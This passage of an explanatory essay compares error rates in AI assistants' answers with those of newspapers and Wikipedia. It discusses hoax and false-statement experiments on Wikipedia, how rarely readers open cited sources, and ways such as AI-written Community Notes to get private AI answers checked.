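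Tests also use different languages and products. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The EBU chose free versions because most people use them, so its results may not apply to paying subscribers. Two studies can therefore differ because of the language, the subscription, the month or the grading, and the headline percentages don't show which.

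### How would human work score?

None of these studies had journalists answer the same questions as the AI assistants, but Scott Maier's survey of people named in newspaper stories gives a rough idea of how accurate human reporting might be. About 70% of his 3,600 questionnaires came back. If each reply concerned a different story, respondents checked about 2,520 stories and found factual errors in 1,220, or 48%.

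In the EBU's published counts, journalists recorded a minor or significant factual inaccuracy in 1,304 of the 2,709 AI answers, which is also 48%.

The match is a coincidence. Maier's respondents knew details that an outside grader would miss, such as their own age or job title. Newspaper stories are also usually longer than chatbot answers and contain more facts that could be wrong. The local reporters in his study had to find things out for themselves, while the assistants could draw on articles journalists had published. Still, the calculation shows that an error in half of all answers does not prove that assistants are less accurate than newspapers.

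The EBU concedes that all media organisations sometimes make errors of this kind, but argues that they have robust processes for correcting them. However, the newspapers Maier studied corrected very few of their faulty stories. Newsrooms do correct some small errors. For example, NPR corrected its story about the Dewey Square study because it had given the wrong employer for a man it quoted.

Researchers at Stanford University estimated in 2025 that at least about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. At least one statement in each contradictory pair must be false, and if only one were false in every pair, about 1.65% of the facts would be false for this reason. The estimate doesn't include errors that no other article contradicts, such as a wrong opening date for a bridge that appears in only one place.

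Contradictions are also a different fault from the unsupported claims that Walden and colleagues counted in Wikipedia biographies. Neither study gives Wikipedia's overall error rate, and neither result is comparable with the EBU's 45%.

### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers could put the same questions to assistants and journalists on the same day. The journalists would need realistic conditions, perhaps a web browser and an hour for each question, and would have to cite their sources as the assistants do. The researchers would then put all the answers into one format and shuffle them, so that graders didn't know which came from people. AI answers often have a recognisable style, so the graders should also guess whether a journalist or an assistant wrote each one. If they usually guessed correctly, the blinding would have failed.

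Graders would have to apply the same definition of an error to every answer. They could record false statements, serious omissions and unsupported citations separately, and count both the affected claims and the affected answers. Two people should grade each answer independently, to show how much the result depends on the grader.

Such a test would require a lot of grading. If journalists made significant factual errors in 15% of their answers and assistants in 20%, the researchers would need about 900 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The EBU's graders reported that checking one answer could take several hours. Even if each check took only two hours, having two people grade each of the 1,800 answers would take 7,200 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

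Publishers and AI companies have opposite interests, so neither should do all of this grading. For each answer, broadcasters could nominate one grader and AI companies another, and a third person could settle disagreements. If the organisers published the answers with both sets of grades, anyone could check whether one side had graded more harshly than the other.

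## Who notices errors in public articles and in private answers

The EBU's graders opened the cited sources because it was their job, but most editorial practices depend on people choosing to do so. A citation exposes an error only if someone follows it, and someone has to notice an error before anyone can correct it. Any reader of a Wikipedia article might notice one, but an AI assistant's answer usually has only one reader.

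### The false biography of John Seigenthaler

On 26 May 2005 an unregistered editor created a short Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. It stated that people had briefly thought Seigenthaler was directly involved in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and that he had then lived in the Soviet Union for 13 years. Both statements were false, and the article cited no sources.

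Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" and changed nothing else. The accusation stayed up for about four months, until a friend told Seigenthaler about it and a colleague replaced the text. Some websites that copied Wikipedia kept the false version for weeks longer. Seigenthaler described the episode in *USA Today*, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) calls it one of the first big controversies about disinformation on Wikipedia. A manager at a Nashville delivery company had written the false text and said he meant it as a joke for a co-worker.

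That December, the English Wikipedia stopped letting unregistered users create articles and adopted a policy on living people with stricter requirements for references. The first change was a weak defence because anyone could open an account. The second helped more because it made such errors easier to act on. The volunteer who fixed the spelling probably couldn't tell whether Seigenthaler had ever been a suspect, but could easily have seen that the accusation had no source.

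On the day of that spelling correction, another unregistered user created an article about Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Australian Aboriginal god. The name was probably "Jared Owens" with the spaces moved. The article was two sentences long and cited nothing, yet nobody spotted the hoax until November 2014. Friends who looked up Seigenthaler might know that his article was wrong, but an article about an invented god had no readers who knew its subject.

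### Magnus's false statements about philosophers

The philosopher P. D. Magnus tested how quickly Wikipedia's editors catch small errors. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), Magnus added invented details to the biographies of dead philosophers in late 2007 and waited 48 hours to see whether anyone would act. The details were one or two sentences long, mostly plausible, and had no citations. Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists all 36 and what happened to them. Here are a few:

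| False statement | What editors did |
|---|---|
| A wild dog mauled Kierkegaard as a boy | Removed it after 2 minutes |
| Wittgenstein paid fines for using strychnine on squirrels | Removed it after 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Spinoza sold stolen jewellery | Flagged it after 8 hours 32 minutes |
| Boethius lost two fingers in a childhood accident | Removed it after 21 hours 9 minutes |
| Kant's friends admired his poetry and passed it around | Nothing |
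| Salomon Maimon died of a wound from a duel | Nothing |

Editors removed 15 of the 36 statements (42%) within 48 hours and flagged three more. They made 14 of the removals in the first eight hours, then removed one more statement and flagged two in the next 40. This suggests that volunteers who watch new edits found most of these errors, and that an error they miss stays in the article until a reader notices it. That can happen by accident. About 52 hours after Magnus claimed that Hume had taken up wrestling, a vandal added obscenities to the article, and the editor who removed them then questioned the wrestling claim.

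Finding one error could also lead an editor to others. An editor who removed an invented detail about Carl Hempel then removed the next two that Magnus had entered. Anderson (2008) notes in *48 Hours on Wikipedia* that editors fixed 20% to 25% of the false statements in this way, although Magnus had tried to make them hard to connect.

Such connections may explain the encouraging result of an earlier test. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reports that Alexander Halavais, another academic, planted several obscure errors, including an Oscar for the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under*. Volunteers removed them all within three hours. If Halavais made the changes from one account, an editor who found one of them could easily have found the rest.

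In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), Magnus repeated the experiment between July and November 2022 with 33 of the same statements, this time entering them one at a time from various internet addresses. Editors corrected 12 (36%) within 48 hours, according to the extract in Bayer's *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (2023). That matches the adjusted 2007 result, which presumably allowed for the linked discoveries. But with only 33 statements, the true rate could be from about 22% to 53%, so Wikipedia's editors may have become noticeably better or worse.

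Magnus removed the errors that survived, so neither experiment shows how long they would have lasted. Other evidence suggests that some would have lasted years. The Signpost (2009) reported a median time of four minutes to correct vandalism, but found that subtle cases could persist for months or years. Wikipedia editors take a median of nearly four years to correct a citation after the cited paper is retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. A retracted paper looks like any other source in a footnote, and so does a real source that doesn't support the AI text citing it. AI text with such a citation would probably survive longer than Magnus's statements, which had no citations.

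### How often readers open a source

For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues recorded how readers of English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in only 0.29% of page views, with a rate of 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. Of the 24 million web addresses that articles cited, 93% received no clicks. Desktop readers hovered over a footnote in 1.4% of views, which shows what the source is but not whether it supports the sentence.

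Even these figures overstate how much checking readers do, because people also click references for other reasons. They clicked more often in short and low-quality articles, which suggests they wanted information the article lacked. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular. But the data exclude anyone who edited Wikipedia during the period, and editors are the people most likely to open a source and repair the page.

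Readers of AI summaries rarely open their sources either. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a source inside it in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

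The 1% may be slightly off. Pew reran the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so its results may differ from what some people originally saw, and it counted clicks on only the first three sources. Google's summaries may also have changed since then. Still, 1% is higher than the rate Piccardi and colleagues found on Wikipedia. The two situations differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no evidence here that readers of AI answers are less careful than Wikipedia readers.

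### What one careful reader can repair

Suppose a Wikipedia article gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, and an assistant gives the same wrong date to everyone who asks. If each error reaches 30,000 people, one in 300 checks the date, and everyone who checks finds the error, about 100 people would notice it in each case. The first to notice it on Wikipedia can correct the page for everyone who comes later, while each of the assistant's users who notices it corrects only their own belief.

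| | One shared article | 30,000 private answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who would check | 100 | 100 |
| Readers who get the wrong date and don't check it | About 300 | 29,900 |

The shared article does about 100 times better with equally careful readers. It keeps much of that advantage even if most checkers miss the error or don't fix it. If only one checker in ten repairs the page, about 3,000 people will read the wrong date before it is fixed, and the other 27,000 will read the right one.

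A page needs enough readers for this to work, however. If each reader independently has a one-in-300 chance of checking, the chance that anyone checks rises with the number of readers:

| Readers | Chance of at least one check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 300 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

Piccardi and colleagues estimated that about 83% of the articles in their data had fewer than 300 views in the four weeks. Most Wikipedia articles may therefore go a month or more without any reader checking a source. Readers click on sources only about two and a half times as often in short articles as in long ones. Obscure articles depend heavily on the volunteers who see an edit when it is new, and the Jar'Edo Wens hoax shows what can happen when they miss one.

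In the blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus considers whether people will simply get used to AI errors, as they did with Wikipedia's. Magnus credits the computer scientist Jim Hendler with the reply that Wikipedia also changed its culture and practices to address some of the worries. ChatGPT has no community that could do the same, so the company behind it would have to organise the checking.

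### Giving private answers more than one reader

Users' reports are the obvious place to start. If 100 of the 30,000 people who received the wrong date noticed it and one in ten of them reported it, the company would have ten reports. Read separately, they might look like ordinary complaints, but if software grouped them by the disputed claim, a reviewer would see ten objections to the same date and could look it up once for everybody. The report form should let users add a source, because a thumbs-down alone could mean the answer was wrong, rude or too long.

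People can't report errors they don't notice, so the company also needs random checks like those *Der Spiegel*'s commission proposed. These are good at finding common errors. If one answer in 100 cites a source that doesn't support it, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten examples. But an accusation that appears in one answer in a million has only about a 0.1% chance of being in that sample. The person accused is much more likely to find it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen discovered that ChatGPT called him a murderer by asking about himself, and a friend alerted Seigenthaler. A company should therefore prioritize reports from people an assistant has made false claims about, even if there is only one report.

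For common questions, the company could publish an answer and have the assistant give it to everyone who asks. Thousands of people asking about Ohio's voter registration deadline could all get the same text, with a link to a public page that shows its sources and earlier versions. An election official who spotted a mistake could then get it fixed for every later user. Until then, everyone would receive the same error, so the company would need to answer challenges quickly, which Grokipedia failed to do when it let more than 13,000 suggestions pile up. This approach can't cover questions that depend on someone's medical history or family quarrel, which are often the reason people want a private answer.

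### Community Notes written by AI

X, formerly Twitter, has people review AI text before it reaches a wide audience. Under its Community Notes programme, users can request a fact-check of a post, and other users write notes that correct it or add context. A note appears on the post only after enough people with different rating histories agree that it is helpful, a rule meant to stop one political camp from approving its own notes. In June 2025 X announced that AI programs could write notes too, though people would still rate them.

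Eight AI bots now write 50% of the notes, according to a headline listed on the *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Renée DiResta, who built a similar bot to correct rumours about the 2026 American midterms, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X therefore controls the platform, the rules for approving notes and many of the writers, which makes the human raters the main outside check.

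In *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) evaluated the system in June 2026 and concluded that the AI notes complement what people write. Some of the researchers helped build Community Notes, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

None of this shows how accurate the AI notes are. Agreement between people who usually disagree is good evidence that a note isn't one-sided, but those people can still share a false belief. To measure accuracy, researchers could give fact-checkers a random sample of approved notes, without saying which ones AI wrote, and have them check each claim against its sources.

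Crowds also leave a lot unchecked. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Meta runs that system separately from X's, and Meta's users may have covered other false posts that the site missed. Still, the result suggests that a crowd may not find the same errors as professionals.

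### What professional fact-checkers think

Between May and September 2025, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers whose organisations operate in 41 countries (*Fact-checking at a crossroads*, 2026). One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and many of the others agreed. They liked its reach and sometimes used it to see which claims were spreading, but complained that notes appear too late, especially on divisive subjects, and that nobody can tell who wrote or rated them.

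The research on lateness is more mixed than these complaints. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chuai and colleagues that found Community Notes did not significantly reduce engagement with misleading posts, perhaps because the notes came too late. They also cite a 2025 paper by Slaughter and colleagues that, according to its title, found that notes reduce the spread of false information and engagement with it. Both could be right, since a note might slow a post's spread after most of its audience has seen it.

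Several fact-checkers worried that users flag posts for political reasons. In support, Bozkurt and colleagues cite Martel and colleagues, who found that politically motivated users are more likely to flag posts. But that paper is titled *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*. Someone has to be motivated to look for errors, and political opponents often are. Requiring agreement among people with different views can then filter out unfair complaints.

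The fact-checkers were cautiously positive about AI writers. Many already used AI to transcribe, summarise and search for earlier fact-checks, and thought it could draft notes faster than volunteers. They feared it would invent sources or misread local politics, and wanted people to make the final decision. Bozkurt and colleagues also mention a small experiment in which AI wrote new notes by combining several existing ones, and raters found these more helpful than the best existing note.

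These opinions date from around the time AI writers arrived on X and don't measure how those writers perform today. Fact-checkers also have a stake in the question, because Meta dropped its professional partners in the United States in favour of community notes. The fact-checkers' proposed division of labour is still sensible. Volunteers with AI help would handle simple claims, such as an old photograph presented as new, and professionals would investigate complicated or potentially harmful ones. An AI company could sort users' reports the same way, sending a disputed bridge date to volunteers and a disputed drug dose to a pharmacist.

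### Privacy, overloaded reviewers and organised groups

Volunteers can rate notes on X because the posts are public. For volunteers to check private AI answers, a company would have to show them something from a private conversation. With the user's permission, it could show only the disputed claim and a proposed correction. If it published answers, it could limit them to questions that at least 1,000 people had asked in much the same form, so that no question pointed to a particular person. Answers to unusual questions would then stay private, even though they already have the fewest people to check them.

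Reviewers' time is limited too. Suppose each note needs 20 ratings for a decision and volunteers supply 10,000 ratings a day, enough to decide 500 notes. If AI programs submit 5,000 notes a day and the volunteers spread their ratings evenly, each note gets two ratings and none gets a decision. According to Miller and colleagues, X requires AI writers to qualify before taking part, sets their quotas partly by how often their notes succeed, and uses other software to save raters' effort. These limits are reasonable, but they could encourage AI writers to avoid divisive claims, on which people seldom agree.

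Some Wikipedia editions have faced a similar shortage of reviewers because they hold back newcomers' edits until a trusted editor approves them. Bayer reports that a study of 17 such editions found that this very effectively kept poor edits from readers and did little to discourage participation. Yet on the Russian edition in 2023, the median wait for an unregistered editor's change was more than 13 days. Someone who asks an assistant about a deadline tomorrow can't wait that long, so human review before publication suits common questions that the company can prepare for.

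Organised groups could abuse any of these systems. If ten reports were enough to change an answer, a company with 50 fake accounts could get an accurate description of its safety record removed. Reports should therefore lead to a check of the evidence before the answer changes. Requiring agreement among people with different rating histories makes cheating harder, though a patient group could build up varied histories first. Indicator has already reported on what it calls a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

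Wikipedia's volunteers uncovered the Orangemoody accounts by comparing public edits. Outsiders could do something similar for an AI company if it published each disputed claim, the number of reports, the evidence and its decision, without naming the people who complained. They could then see a sudden burst of complaints about one true claim.
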